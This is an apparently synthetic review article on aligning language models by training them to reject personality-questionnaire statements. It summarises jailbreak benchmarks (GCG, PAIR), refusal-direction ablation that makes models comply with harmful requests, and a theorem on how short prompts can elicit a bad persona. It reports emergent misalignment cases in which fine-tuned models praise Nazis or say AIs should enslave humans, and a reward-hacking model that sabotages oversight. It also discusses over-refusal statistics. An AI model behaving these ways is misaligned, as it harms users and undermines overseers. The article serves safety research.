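# Psychometric personality traits as a basis for aligning language models without harm-refusal data

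## Personality questionnaires, refusal training and the measurement of safety

Personality-based alignment is a proposed way of making language models decline to help with harmful acts. Developers usually do this through refusal training, in which they collect harmful requests, write a refusal for each, and train the model to produce it. Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Personality Alignment*, give "How to make a bomb", followed by a refusal, as a typical example. Personality-based alignment instead uses statements from personality questionnaires. Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, paired "I take advantage of others" and dozens of similar self-descriptions with the fixed reply "I do not agree with this statement". None of the statements mentions bombs, drugs or malware. The question is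 whether a model that learns to reject such descriptions of itself will also refuse harmful requests, such as the one about making a bomb.

The claim that language models can be aligned through personality traits could mean that traits influence how safely a model behaves, that training on traits makes a given model safer, or that such training could replace refusal data altogether. Each claim is stronger than the one before, and an experiment can establish the first without establishing the last.

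### How a questionnaire measures a trait

A trait is a lasting tendency to think, feel or act in a certain way. Psychologists cannot observe a trait such as conscientiousness directly, so they infer it from people's answers to many questionnaire statements, called items. Respondents rate how accurately each item describes them. Positive items describe the desirable end of a trait ("Pay attention to details"), and negative items describe the undesirable end ("Shirk my duties").

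Much of the work on language models takes its items from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a website that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg oversaw from its launch in 1998 until his death in March 2026. It holds over 3,000 items and more than 250 scales, each a set of items that count towards one score. Everything on it is in the public domain, so users may reword the items, reorder them, or replace the usual five-step rating with agree or disagree. According to the site, such changes rarely affect results much, at least with human respondents.

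Under the IPIP scoring rule, a positive item earns 1 point for "very inaccurate" and 5 for "very accurate". Negative items run the other way, and the trait score is the sum. Three conscientiousness items might come out like this:

| Item | Direction | Answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay attention to details | positive | moderately accurate | 4 |
| Follow a schedule | positive | neither accurate nor inaccurate | 3 |
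| Shirk my duties | negative | very inaccurate | 5 |

The total is 12, on a scale that runs from 3 to 15. The reversal limits how much people can raise their score by agreeing with everything. Someone who ticks "very accurate" three times gets 5 + 5 + 1 = 11 instead of 15. On a scale with equal numbers of positive and negative items, that person would score in the middle.

Reliability is the consistency of the measurement. Its most common index, Cronbach's alpha, depends (in its standardised form) on the number of items, $k$, and their average correlation with one another, $\bar r$:

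$$\alpha = \frac{k\,\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar r}$$

Ten items with an average correlation of only 0.30 give a Cronbach's alpha of 0.81, close to the 0.80 that IPIP reports for a ten-item orderliness scale. Three items with the same average correlation give 0.56. A single item is therefore a weak sign of a trait, and a questionnaire gains reliability by summing many items.

Validity is harder to establish than reliability, since a reliable test may consistently measure the wrong thing. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari et al., 2023) applied the usual psychological checks to 18 models. A test has convergent validity if its scores correlate strongly with other measures of the same trait, discriminant validity if they correlate only weakly with measures of different traits, and criterion validity if they correlate with outcomes that theory links to the trait.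 A model could describe itself as agreeable on every item and still not behave agreeably in other tasks. Safety depends on behavior, and models' self-descriptions have a mixed record of predicting it.

### The Big Five, the Dark Triad and the choice of traits

The Big Five, the standard model of personality, sorts differences between people into five broad traits. The descriptions below follow the facets listed in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024). The items come from the 50-item questionnaire on the IPIP site, which scores neuroticism in reverse, as emotional stability.

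| Trait | What it covers | Positive item | Negative item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | imagination, aesthetics, ideas, values | Have a vivid imagination | Am not interested in abstract ideas |
| Conscientiousness | order, dutifulness, self-discipline, deliberation | Am always prepared | Shirk my duties |
| Extraversion | warmth, sociability, assertiveness, excitement seeking | Start conversations | Don't talk a lot |
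| Agreeableness | trust, straightforwardness, altruism, modesty | Sympathize with others' feelings | Insult people |
| Emotional stability | low anxiety, hostility, depression and impulsiveness | Am relaxed most of the time | Get irritated easily |

Another IPIP scale includes "Take advantage of others" and "Put people under pressure" as negative agreeableness items. The conscientiousness items in the same set lean towards obeying rules, with "Try to follow the rules" as a positive item and "Break rules" as a negative one.

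The Dark Triad is a separate group of three antagonistic traits. Machiavellianism combines a cynical view of the world with strategic manipulation. Narcissism covers grandiosity, entitlement and a wish to dominate. Psychopathy combines impulsivity and thrill-seeking with low empathy and low anxiety. The usual short questionnaire has 27 items, nine per trait. Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) note in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* that its scores correlate strongly with low agreeableness.

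Merzouk and colleagues chose three of the Big Five traits for safety training: conscientiousness for rule-following and responsibility, agreeableness for cooperation and empathy, and emotional stability for calm under stress. Research on people offers some support for this choice. According to the review *Pathways to antisocial behavior*, these three traits explain the most about antisocial behaviour among the Big Five, and low agreeableness is the most robust contributor. *From Stable Traits to Dynamic Mechanisms*, a review of personality among prisoners, places low conscientiousness and poor self-control in the common core of such behaviour. In *A meta-analysis of the relations between personality and workplace deviance* (2019), conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism were clearly related to misconduct at work, while openness and extraversion added little.

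In the same meta-analysis, the trait most strongly related to misconduct was honesty-humility, a sixth trait that the rival HEXACO model adds and that has no scale of its own in the Big Five. Items from the three chosen traits may therefore miss much of the trait that matters most. Emotional stability is also a doubtful safeguard. Calm people misbehave less on average, but calmness does not make a person who cares nothing for others any safer. Low anxiety is part of psychopathy, and when Fitz and colleagues set out to imitate the Dark Triad in language models, they combined low agreeableness and low conscientiousness with high extraversion and, in some profiles, low neuroticism.

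Ordinary post-training already moves models towards two of the three traits. Lee and colleagues gave nine models a test of 8,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. They found that alignment tuning, the stage in which developers train a model on desired answers and human preferences, raised agreeableness and conscientiousness and lowered the Dark Triad traits. The traits therefore change along with safety training, but this does not establish whether they contribute to safety.

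### Refusal training and attack success

In refusal training, developers either fine-tune a model directly on written refusals or use reinforcement learning, which gives higher rewards to answers that human or automated raters prefer. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) write in *HarmBench* that this often produces a refusal mechanism, by which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out. The data sets can be large; the refusal-based method that Merzouk and colleagues used for comparison required 4,947 harmful prompts with refusals, plus 165,297 harmless prompts to keep the model useful.

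HarmBench is a common test of how well such a mechanism holds up. It contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that involve images, in areas such as cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, harassment and misinformation. Testers put each behaviour to a model as a plain request or as a jailbreak, an input written to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. A classifier, usually another language model, then judges the answers. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs that get a harmful answer:

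$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\,y\big)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_N$ are the test inputs aimed at a behaviour $y$, $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer, and $c$ equals 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 if not. A lower ASR is safer. A clear attempt at the behaviour counts as a success for the attacker, so a model that writes buggy spyware still fails the test. Mazeika and colleagues found that the permitted length of the answer alone could change ASR by up to 30% under older scoring methods, so figures from papers with different set-ups are not reliably comparable.

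Models trained to refuse harmful requests are known to refuse the examples they were trained on but comply when an attacker rephrases the request or uses a new kind of attack. Mazeika and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a model against a pool of 180 attack prompts that they kept updating with GCG, an attack that searches automatically for text likely to draw out the harmful answer. GCG then succeeded against their model in 5.9% of cases, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust open models of the time. The improvement was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, including PAIR and TAP, which use a language model to devise the jailbreak. Across 18 attack methods and 33 models, they found no model that was robust to every attack.

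### Over-refusal and usefulness

The other known weakness is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, often because they look harmful. For example, a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting tricks to watch for should get an answer. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built *OR-Bench* to measure over-refusal. They had a language model write harmful prompts and turn each into several harmless ones on the same theme, then kept those that a majority of three other models classified as safe. The benchmark contains 80,000 of these prompts in ten categories, plus 600 toxic ones to detect models that answer everything. Most later work uses a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts, each refused by at least three of the leading models of 2024, so refusal rates on this subset are far higher than ordinary users would see.

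Cui and colleagues tested 32 models, all now superseded. Refusal rates on the hard subset of harmless prompts ranged from 3.0% (Llama 3.1 70B) to 99.8% (Claude 2.1). The rank correlation between refusing toxic prompts and refusing harmless ones was 0.89. Most developers had made their models safer in a way that also made them refuse more harmless prompts. GPT-3.5-turbo showed the same tradeoff across versions. Between its first and last tested versions, its refusal rate on the hard harmless prompts fell from 57.4% to 12.7%, but the last version refused only 62% of the toxic ones.

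ASR by itself is blind to this exchange. Take 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that look alarming, and two imaginary models:

| | Harmful requests answered | ASR | Harmless requests refused | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 of 100 | 0% | 100 of 100 | 100% |
| Discriminates fairly well | 5 of 100 | 5% | 10 of 100 | 10% |

A useless model can have the best attack success rate (ASR), and some real models are close to useless. Le and colleagues tested Llama 2 after latent adversarial training on harmful requests, a method that disturbs a model's inner workings during training so that its refusals become harder to break. The trained model's ASR was at most 1% on six kinds of attack, but its score on harmless prompts had dropped from 0.78 to 0.13.

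Researchers therefore also report utility, meaning performance on ordinary tasks. The usual benchmarks are MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and MT-Bench (conversation). These benchmarks detect a loss of capability but do not reliably detect excessive refusal because, as Merzouk and colleagues point out, their questions are so plainly harmless that a model which refuses anything sensitive can still answer them. A claim of improved safety needs figures for ASR, over-refusal and utility.

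### Activations and the refusal direction

While a model processes text, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where similar inputs tend to lie close together. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction in this space strongly influenced whether a chat model refused.

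The calculation is short. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) gives it as the average activation over prompts that the model refused, minus the average over prompts that it answered:

$$r = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N} h(x)$$

$R$ and $N$ are the refused and the answered prompts, and $h(x)$ is the activation for prompt $x$ at a given layer. Suppose a layer had only two numbers, with an average of (5, 2) for refused prompts and (1, 2) for answered ones. The refusal direction would be (4, 0), because the averages differ only in the first number. Erasing this direction from a new activation of (6, 3) would set the first number to zero, leaving (0, 3). Arditi and colleagues did the equivalent at every layer of real models, and the models began to comply with harmful requests. When the researchers added the direction instead, the models refused harmless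 requests.

Later studies found more than one direction involved in refusal. *Minionese* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which families of directions could each control refusal, and another that separated a direction for harmfulness from the one for refusal. Under some jailbreaks, the model's activations still marked a request as harmful even though the model answered it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found a distinct direction for each of eleven sets of refusals, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

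Training a model to agree or disagree with questionnaire items might only push it along a refusal direction. In that case, its attack success rate (ASR) should fall while over-refusal rises, and the training would be an indirect way of teaching it to refuse. If the model instead became better at acting on the difference between harmful and harmless requests, ASR should fall with little increase in over-refusal.

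### Three meanings of "without harm-refusal data"

Advocates of trait training describe it as safety without harmful examples. The weakest reading of this claim is that the *added* training contains no harmful requests. Latent personality alignment, the method used by both Le and Merzouk and their colleagues, meets this condition because its training examples are questionnaire-style statements, each paired with a fixed answer of agree or disagree.

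A stricter reading also rules out refusal text, and the original training data contained some. Merzouk and colleagues began every training example with an instruction adapted from the IPIP's directions. Its last sentence allowed the model to decline questions that conflicted with its values and supplied the wording of a refusal. They noticed the problem and retrained the model without that sentence. The attack success rate on direct requests was then 4%, within the normal variation between runs, so the method can work without refusal text as well.

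On the strictest reading of "without harm-refusal data", a model must have had no refusal training at any stage, and neither study meets that standard. Le and colleagues started from Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned to refuse harmful requests. The Llama 2 model answered only 3% of direct harmful requests before any training on personality items. Merzouk and colleagues describe their main starting model, Qwen3-8B, as heavily safety-tuned. They also tried Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was much less safe to begin with, with an attack success rate between 68% and 81% depending on the attack, but it may still have had some refusal training. In all these cases, the personality items could be reinforcing refusals learned from earlier harm data. Only an experiment on a model with no such training could show that traits can replace that data.

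## Why traits might carry over to safe behaviour

If training on questionnaire items changes how a model handles harmful requests, it must do so through something the model learned earlier. The argument is that human language reflects which behaviours go together in people, and a model that learns to predict this language also learns these associations. Training that changes one behaviour, such as whether the model describes itself as exploitative, should then change the behaviours associated with it, including its willingness to help with a crime.

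### From words about people to simulated characters

The lexical hypothesis, which is older than language models, holds that people coin words for the differences between people that matter to them, and that the more a difference matters, the more likely a language is to have a single word for it. Lewis Goldberg, the founder of the IPIP, was among its best-known advocates. Psychologists working on this assumption took trait adjectives from dictionaries and asked people to rate themselves or their acquaintances on each one. They then applied factor analysis, a method that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated ratings. They repeatedly found five dimensions in English, which became the Big Five.

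The hypothesis is about vocabulary, and the correlations came from people's ratings, so neither proves that ordinary text contains the same pattern. But it probably contains a similar one. Novels, news reports and forum quarrels describe what particular people did, and a character who cheats his business partner in one chapter is seldom honest in the next. The pattern does not have to be true of real people for a model to learn it. If writers regularly portray people who insult others as thieves too, a model will learn to predict theft by characters who insult others.

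Simulator theory describes what a model does with such expectations. It goes back to "Simulators", an essay that the pseudonymous writer Janus published in September 2022. *Janus Simulators*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that earlier writers on AI safety had debated agents, which pursue a goal on their own, genies, which carry out orders, and oracles, which answer questions. Janus argued that GPT-style models are none of these. A model that predicts text learns to continue any document plausibly, including the speech and actions of the people in it. Such a character, with its typical traits, is called a persona. The same model can write as a nurse or a swindler, depending on the text so far, so it has no single personality until the context or further training favours some personas over others.

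### Personas as a weighted mixture

Le and colleagues name simulator theory as the foundation of latent personality alignment. They also cite Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, who put a version of the idea into mathematics. A language model assigns a probability to every possible text. Wolf and colleagues write this distribution, $P$, as a weighted sum of an ill-behaved component $P_-$ and a well-behaved component $P_+$:

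$$P = \alpha\,P_- + (1-\alpha)\,P_+$$

The weight $\alpha$ is the share of the ill-behaved component before anyone has entered a prompt. A prompt $s$ changes the weights, because it is more probable under one component than under the other. By Bayes' rule, the new weight of the ill-behaved component is

$$\alpha(s) = \frac{\alpha\,P_-(s)}{\alpha\,P_-(s) + (1-\alpha)\,P_+(s)}$$

For example, suppose a model is a mixture of a bad persona with weight 0.10 and a good one with weight 0.90. Training teaches it to reject the item "I take advantage of others". The good persona would reject the item with probability 0.95 and the bad one with probability 0.3, since even bad characters sometimes deny being bad. If training has the same effect as observing this answer, it multiplies each persona's weight by that persona's probability of rejecting the item. An attacker then writes a prompt that is 100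 times as probable under the bad persona as under the good one.

| | Bad persona | Good persona | Bad persona's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| After the item answer | 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.030 | 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855 | 0.034 |
| After the attacker's prompt | 0.030 × 100 = 3.0 | 0.855 × 1 = 0.855 | 0.78 |

The item answer cut the bad persona's share by about two thirds, but one prompt more than reversed this. Each further answer like it would divide the odds of the bad persona by about three, so four more would cancel the prompt's effect. If the attacker then doubled the length of the prompt, making it 10,000 times as probable under the bad persona, the share would return to 0.78 even with those four answers. The calculation also overstates how much extra items help, because it treats each one as independent evidence, and items about the same trait largely repeat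 one another.

Wolf and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They score every sentence for a given behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and they make two assumptions about the ill-behaved component. Its average score must stay at or below some negative number $\gamma$ whatever the prompt. It must also remain distinguishable from the well-behaved component, which means that each further sentence drawn from it favours it over the other by more than $\beta$ on average, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Under these assumptions, some prompt brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$, for any $\epsilon > 0$, and its length in sentences is

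$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

Reweighting offers limited protection because the prompt length needed to bring out the ill-behaved component grows only logarithmically as that component's weight shrinks. If $\beta = 10$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\log(1/\alpha) = 20$, all plausible values by the paper's estimates, the component has a weight of about two in a billion, and a prompt of 2.4 sentences is enough to bring it out. Cutting the weight by a factor of a thousand raises the required length to 3.1 sentences.

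Wolf and colleagues tried the attack on Llama 2 13B chat, with agreeableness as one of the behaviours tested. Nobody knows how to extract the true components of a model, so they used a copy fine-tuned to be disagreeable as a stand-in and fed its text to the original model. Their fit predicted that the original would become disagreeable after about three sentences, which was close to what happened. A standard instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. They also estimated $\beta$ for a version of the model without alignment tuning, and it was only a fifth as large. They conjecture that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and therefore easier to trigger on purpose.

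Any distribution can be split into a better and a worse part, but the theorem applies only if the worse part stays bad under every prompt and stays distinguishable from the better part. People often overlook these assumptions and take the theorem to mean that any behaviour with non-zero probability can be elicited. A defence could succeed by eliminating the worse part or making it indistinguishable from the better part, but reducing its weight only means that the attack has to be longer.

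Le and colleagues accept this criticism of ordinary fine-tuning. They think it favours a chosen persona but leaves the others for an attacker to bring out. Latent personality alignment therefore adds an adversary, which disturbs the model's activations during training to bring out the unwanted answer. Under the mixture model, this is not guaranteed to remove the bad component, so experiments are needed to test whether it does enough in practice.

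### Training as evidence about a character

The example treated training as an observation about the model's character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defend this view at length in *The Persona Selection Model*. On their account, pre-training (the stage in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text) produces a distribution over personas, and post-training updates it. When developers train a model to give answer $y$ to input $x$, personas that would give that answer become more probable and the others less so. The result is still a distribution, so the conversation can shift it further. *The Persona Selection Model* explains many-shot jailbreaks as such a shift, since a prompt full of examples in which an assistant complies with harmful requests is overwhelming evidence that this assistant complies with everything.

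On this account, developers can ask of each training example what sort of person would respond to $x$ with $y$. For personality items, the hope is that the answer is a decent person, since someone who sincerely denies taking advantage of others probably is one. There is also some evidence that training on statements about an assistant can change what it does. Marks and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German". When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so.

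But manipulative people deny taking advantage of others, just as decent people do, so a model trained to give only flattering answers about itself might become more like the manipulative ones. Marks and colleagues have a similar worry about other kinds of training. They predict, for example, that a model trained to deny having a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) when it has one will adopt a persona that is more willing to lie. In the worked example, training reduced the bad persona's share only because that persona tended to answer honestly, rejecting the item with a probability of just 0.3. If it had been as likely to reject the item as the good persona, its share would have stayed at exactly 0.10.

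Some attacks may not work through personas. The strings that GCG finds can be near-gibberish that doesn't suggest a malicious character. Marks and colleagues think these strings exploit faults in the underlying model and corrupt its portrayal of the assistant. If so, choosing a better persona would do little against these attacks. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account covers.

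### Emergent misalignment and persona features

The best evidence that narrow training can change broad dispositions is emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads beyond the task a model was trained on. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant wrote code with security holes and did not mention them. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to recommend violence, praise Nazi ideology and declare that AIs should enslave humans in reply to harmless questions unrelated to code. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for the original model. The rate was about 50% for the more capable GPT-4.1.

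In the control experiments, models did not become broadly misaligned when trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues infer that the assistant's apparent intent matters more than the content of its answers. This fits the persona selection account well, because someone who slips security holes into a customer's program is probably malicious, unlike someone who supplies them because the customer asked.

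Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the mechanism of emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o. They first reproduced the effect by fine-tuning the model on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Then they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many features, each with its own direction in activation space. Out of 2.1 million features, they took the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the harmful fine-tuning and tested the effect of strengthening or weakening each one. Of the ten features that controlled misalignment most strongly, the most effective was one they named the "toxic persona". Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their bad behaviour. Marks and colleagues point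 out that the feature is also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training documents.

Later work has strengthened the link to pre-training. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found comparable features in four open-weight models. Strengthening single features produced misaligned answers in up to 62% of cases. Among a million web documents, the texts most closely tied to these features were stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) answers the possible objection that such features only describe a model that has already gone wrong. It extracts a set of persona directions before any misaligned model exists and compares their effect with that of random directions.

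Personas do not seem to depend on earlier refusal training. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. Betley and colleagues found the effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a base model with no post-training, though they had to embed their questions in program code because the fine-tuned model answered everything with code. The connections between one bad behaviour and another therefore seem to come from pre-training.

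Three findings weaken the case for personality items. First, Betley and colleagues report that models trained on insecure code mostly kept refusing explicit harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly misaligned. A model's general disposition can therefore change without its refusals changing, and vice versa, but trait training aims to change refusals by changing the disposition.

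Emergent misalignment is also less consistent than the headline results suggest. When Wang and colleagues trained a model that exploited loopholes in real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Training on incorrect answers written by humans, rather than synthetic ones, produced broad misalignment only if the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. Another possible explanation, besides a shift between personas, is that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep its personas apart. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers this possibility and proposes an experiment to find out whether the assistant's persona can shift without such damage.

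Finally, nearly all of this evidence is about models getting worse, and the mixture model gives a reason to expect improvement to be harder. In the worked example, rejecting the item lowered the bad persona's share from 0.10 to 0.034. The bad persona agrees that it takes advantage of others with probability 0.7 and the good one with probability 0.05, so training the model to *agree* would have raised the bad persona's share to 0.61. A clear sign of malice therefore shifts an assistant that already behaves well much more than another sign of decency does. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to realign a model that had learned to write insecure code, but returning a model to its earlier state is easier than making a normal model safer.

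### Do safety behaviours go together across models?

If one underlying disposition governed safety, models that did well on one safety test should tend to do well on the others. Two groups have checked this. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues compared the scores of 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations, including tests of deception, sycophancy, harmful requests and cheating on programming tasks. The average rank correlation between two evaluations was 0.107, which is weak but above chance, since 95% of the averages in a permutation test fell between −0.019 and 0.029. The first principal component, the single dimension that captures the most variation between models, explained 28.2% of the variance, compared with 15.3% to 20.8% expected by chance.

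With a correlation of 0.107, a model's result on one test is almost useless for predicting its result on another, but the average over many tests is more reliable. If the 33 evaluations were treated as items on a questionnaire, their Cronbach's alpha would be about 0.80, as good as a typical personality scale. Training that strengthened whatever the evaluations share could therefore raise a model's average score without much changing its score on any particular one, such as refusal of harmful requests. Jagadeesh and colleagues were encouraged by the result and went on to train a model on beneficial traits in realistic conversations. But the scores might correlate even without a common trait, because all 13 models came from one company and spanned several generations, and the newer models may be better at most things.

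The second analysis had many more models but fewer tests. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a collaboration between independent researchers and the UK AI Security Institute, collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They scored them with a method from educational testing, in which the probability that model $m$ gives the desired answer to question $j$ is

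$$P(x_{mj}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_m - b_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's level on the benchmark, $b_j$ is the difficulty of the question, and $a_j$ is how sharply the question separates models above that difficulty from models below it. This gave each model one level per benchmark. For the 134 models with complete scores, the researchers then asked how many underlying factors could account for the correlations between the eight levels.

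One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly. Two explained 69%, still short of the usual standard of fit, and three explained 77% and met it. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues named the three factors after the benchmarks that belonged to them:

| Factor | Main benchmarks | Correlation with refusal strictness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB; OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | – |
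| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | 0.01 |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | 0.65 |

The factor labels are approximate. Do-Not-Answer, for instance, tests whether models refuse harmful requests, yet it was grouped with truthfulness. The researchers could not settle on two factors or three, but a single factor clearly did not fit.

These results count against the simplest version of the trait argument, which predicts that a conscientious and agreeable character will both tell the truth and decline to help with crimes. Across these models, truthfulness and strictness were almost unrelated. Both studies of latent personality alignment measured their success on HarmBench, but good performance on HarmBench falls at the same end of a factor as over-refusal. Models that did well on it tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, with a correlation of about −0.7, the same trade-off that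 Cui and colleagues had found.

Both analyses are limited because they compare different models, while trait training changes one model. Developers can tune refusals and truthfulness separately, and if some invest in one and some in the other, the two will look unrelated even if a change of persona would move both. A correlation across models may equally reflect developers' habits rather than personas. The data support some shared structure and count against a single safety trait, but they cannot show how training on personality items would change a given model.

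### Do human trait patterns hold in models?

A more basic objection is that correlations between human traits need not exist in models. Among people, low agreeableness and antisocial behaviour go together partly because of genes, upbringing and peers. A language model has none of these, so its developers can train it both to be polite and to write malware. Its answers to questionnaires also shift with the wording and context, and Merzouk and colleagues acknowledge in their survey of earlier work that these answers often fail to predict its behaviour.

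Traits could carry over to a model without their human causes if the model reuses what it has learned about human characters. Marks and colleagues collect evidence that models do this. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one feature is active both when the model faces an ethical dilemma and when it reads a story about a character who faces one. In Claude Opus 4.5, a feature for holding back one's true thoughts is active both in stories about people who conceal their feelings and when the model does not reveal information it has. Other researchers have found a direction in activation space that separates the assistant from other personas. The same direction exists in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional human characters.

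Marks and colleagues caution that features a model has kept from pre-training may be easier for researchers to interpret than those it acquired later, in which case the known examples would overstate how much the model reuses. Reusing a concept also doesn't guarantee that the model preserves its correlations with other traits. For example, a model may use the same feature for its own dishonesty and for a fictional liar's without linking dishonesty to cruelty as strongly as they are linked in people or novels.

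Merzouk and colleagues' approach depends on a still more specific hypothesis, that a model's representations of personality "share latent structure with harm avoidance", so that making the personality representations robust also protects harm avoidance. Testing this requires an experiment that changes a model's answers to personality items and then measures how it responds to harmful requests, because neither the human data nor the correlations between models can settle it.

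## How latent personality alignment trains a model

Latent personality alignment (LPA) adapts latent adversarial training (LAT), a defence against jailbreaks and other failures that remain after ordinary fine-tuning. The training procedure is almost the same, but LPA uses questionnaire items instead of harmful requests.

### Latent adversarial training

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks so that it learns to withstand them. Attacking through text is slow, because a method such as GCG has to try many replacement words and check whether each one makes the harmful answer more likely. Activations are easier to attack because they are numbers that a program can change by any small amount, and the gradient (how an answer's probability changes with each number) directly gives the most effective small change. LAT therefore alters the activations and leaves the text of the request unchanged.

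*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the version of latent adversarial training that LPA builds on. In this version, the disturbance pushes the model towards a particular bad answer, whereas in earlier versions it only had to push the model away from the correct one. For jailbreaks, each training example has a harmful request $x$, a refusal $y^+$ and a harmful answer $y^-$.

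Training alternates between an inner and an outer step. The inner step searches for the disturbance $\delta$ that best brings out the harmful answer:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\Big[-\log P_\theta(y^-\mid x,\delta)-\log\big(1-P_\theta(y^+\mid x,\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The outer step then changes the model so that it refuses despite this disturbance:

$$\min_\theta\Big[-\log P_\theta(y^+\mid x,\delta^*)-\log\big(1-P_\theta(y^-\mid x,\delta^*)\big)\Big]+L_{\text{benign}}(\theta)$$

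Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. $P_\theta(y\mid x,\delta)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to request $x$ when the disturbance $\delta$ is added to its activations. $-\log p$ is zero when $p$ is 1 and grows as $p$ falls, so minimizing it makes an answer more likely. $\|\delta\|_2$ is the length of the disturbance, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the radius $\varepsilon$ is the maximum length allowed. Without that limit, the inner step could overwrite the activations completely, leaving nothing of the original request.

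The last term, $L_{\text{benign}}$, involves no disturbance and protects the model's usefulness on harmless requests. Sheshadri and colleagues used two forms. One trains the model on good answers to harmless prompts, and the other penalises departures from the original model's word probabilities.

They attacked activations because fine-tuning seems to suppress harmful abilities without removing them, so a new jailbreak can bring them back. Disturbing the activations can imitate the effect of many jailbreaks, including ones nobody has written yet. On Llama 3 8B, an attack in which the attacker writes the opening of the model's answer succeeded in 48.8% of cases before training, 13.5% after ordinary refusal training and 6.8% after LAT. The MMLU score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. On Llama 2, LAT took about nine times as much computation as refusal training, while Mazeika and colleagues' GCG-based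 training took more than 6,500 times as much.

Another of their experiments is closer to what LPA attempts. They tried to remove backdoors, hidden trigger phrases that switch on harmful behaviour, from five models without knowing the triggers. Preference training alone had little or no effect, but the same training with LAT worked far better on all five. LAT can therefore correct a model's behaviour on inputs that never appear in training. However, the training data still contained harmful text, and the disturbances pushed the models towards harmful answers. LPA has to generalise further, from self-descriptions to requests for bombs and malware.

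It is also unclear how thoroughly LAT corrects a model. Sheshadri and colleagues made models unlearn hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, then trained them repeatedly on just two examples of it. This recovered 74.7% of the lost performance when the unlearning had not used LAT, and 59.9% when it had. Much of the knowledge evidently remained. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) found that LAT concentrates refusal more strongly in two directions of activation space than ordinary safety fine-tuning does.

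### The items and the fixed answers

Merzouk and colleagues took their training data from the IPIP items for their three chosen traits. They kept 66 negative items and dropped the positive ones, which had made the trained model less useful. The desired answer to every item is "I do not agree with this statement", while the disturbance is meant to produce "I agree with this statement".

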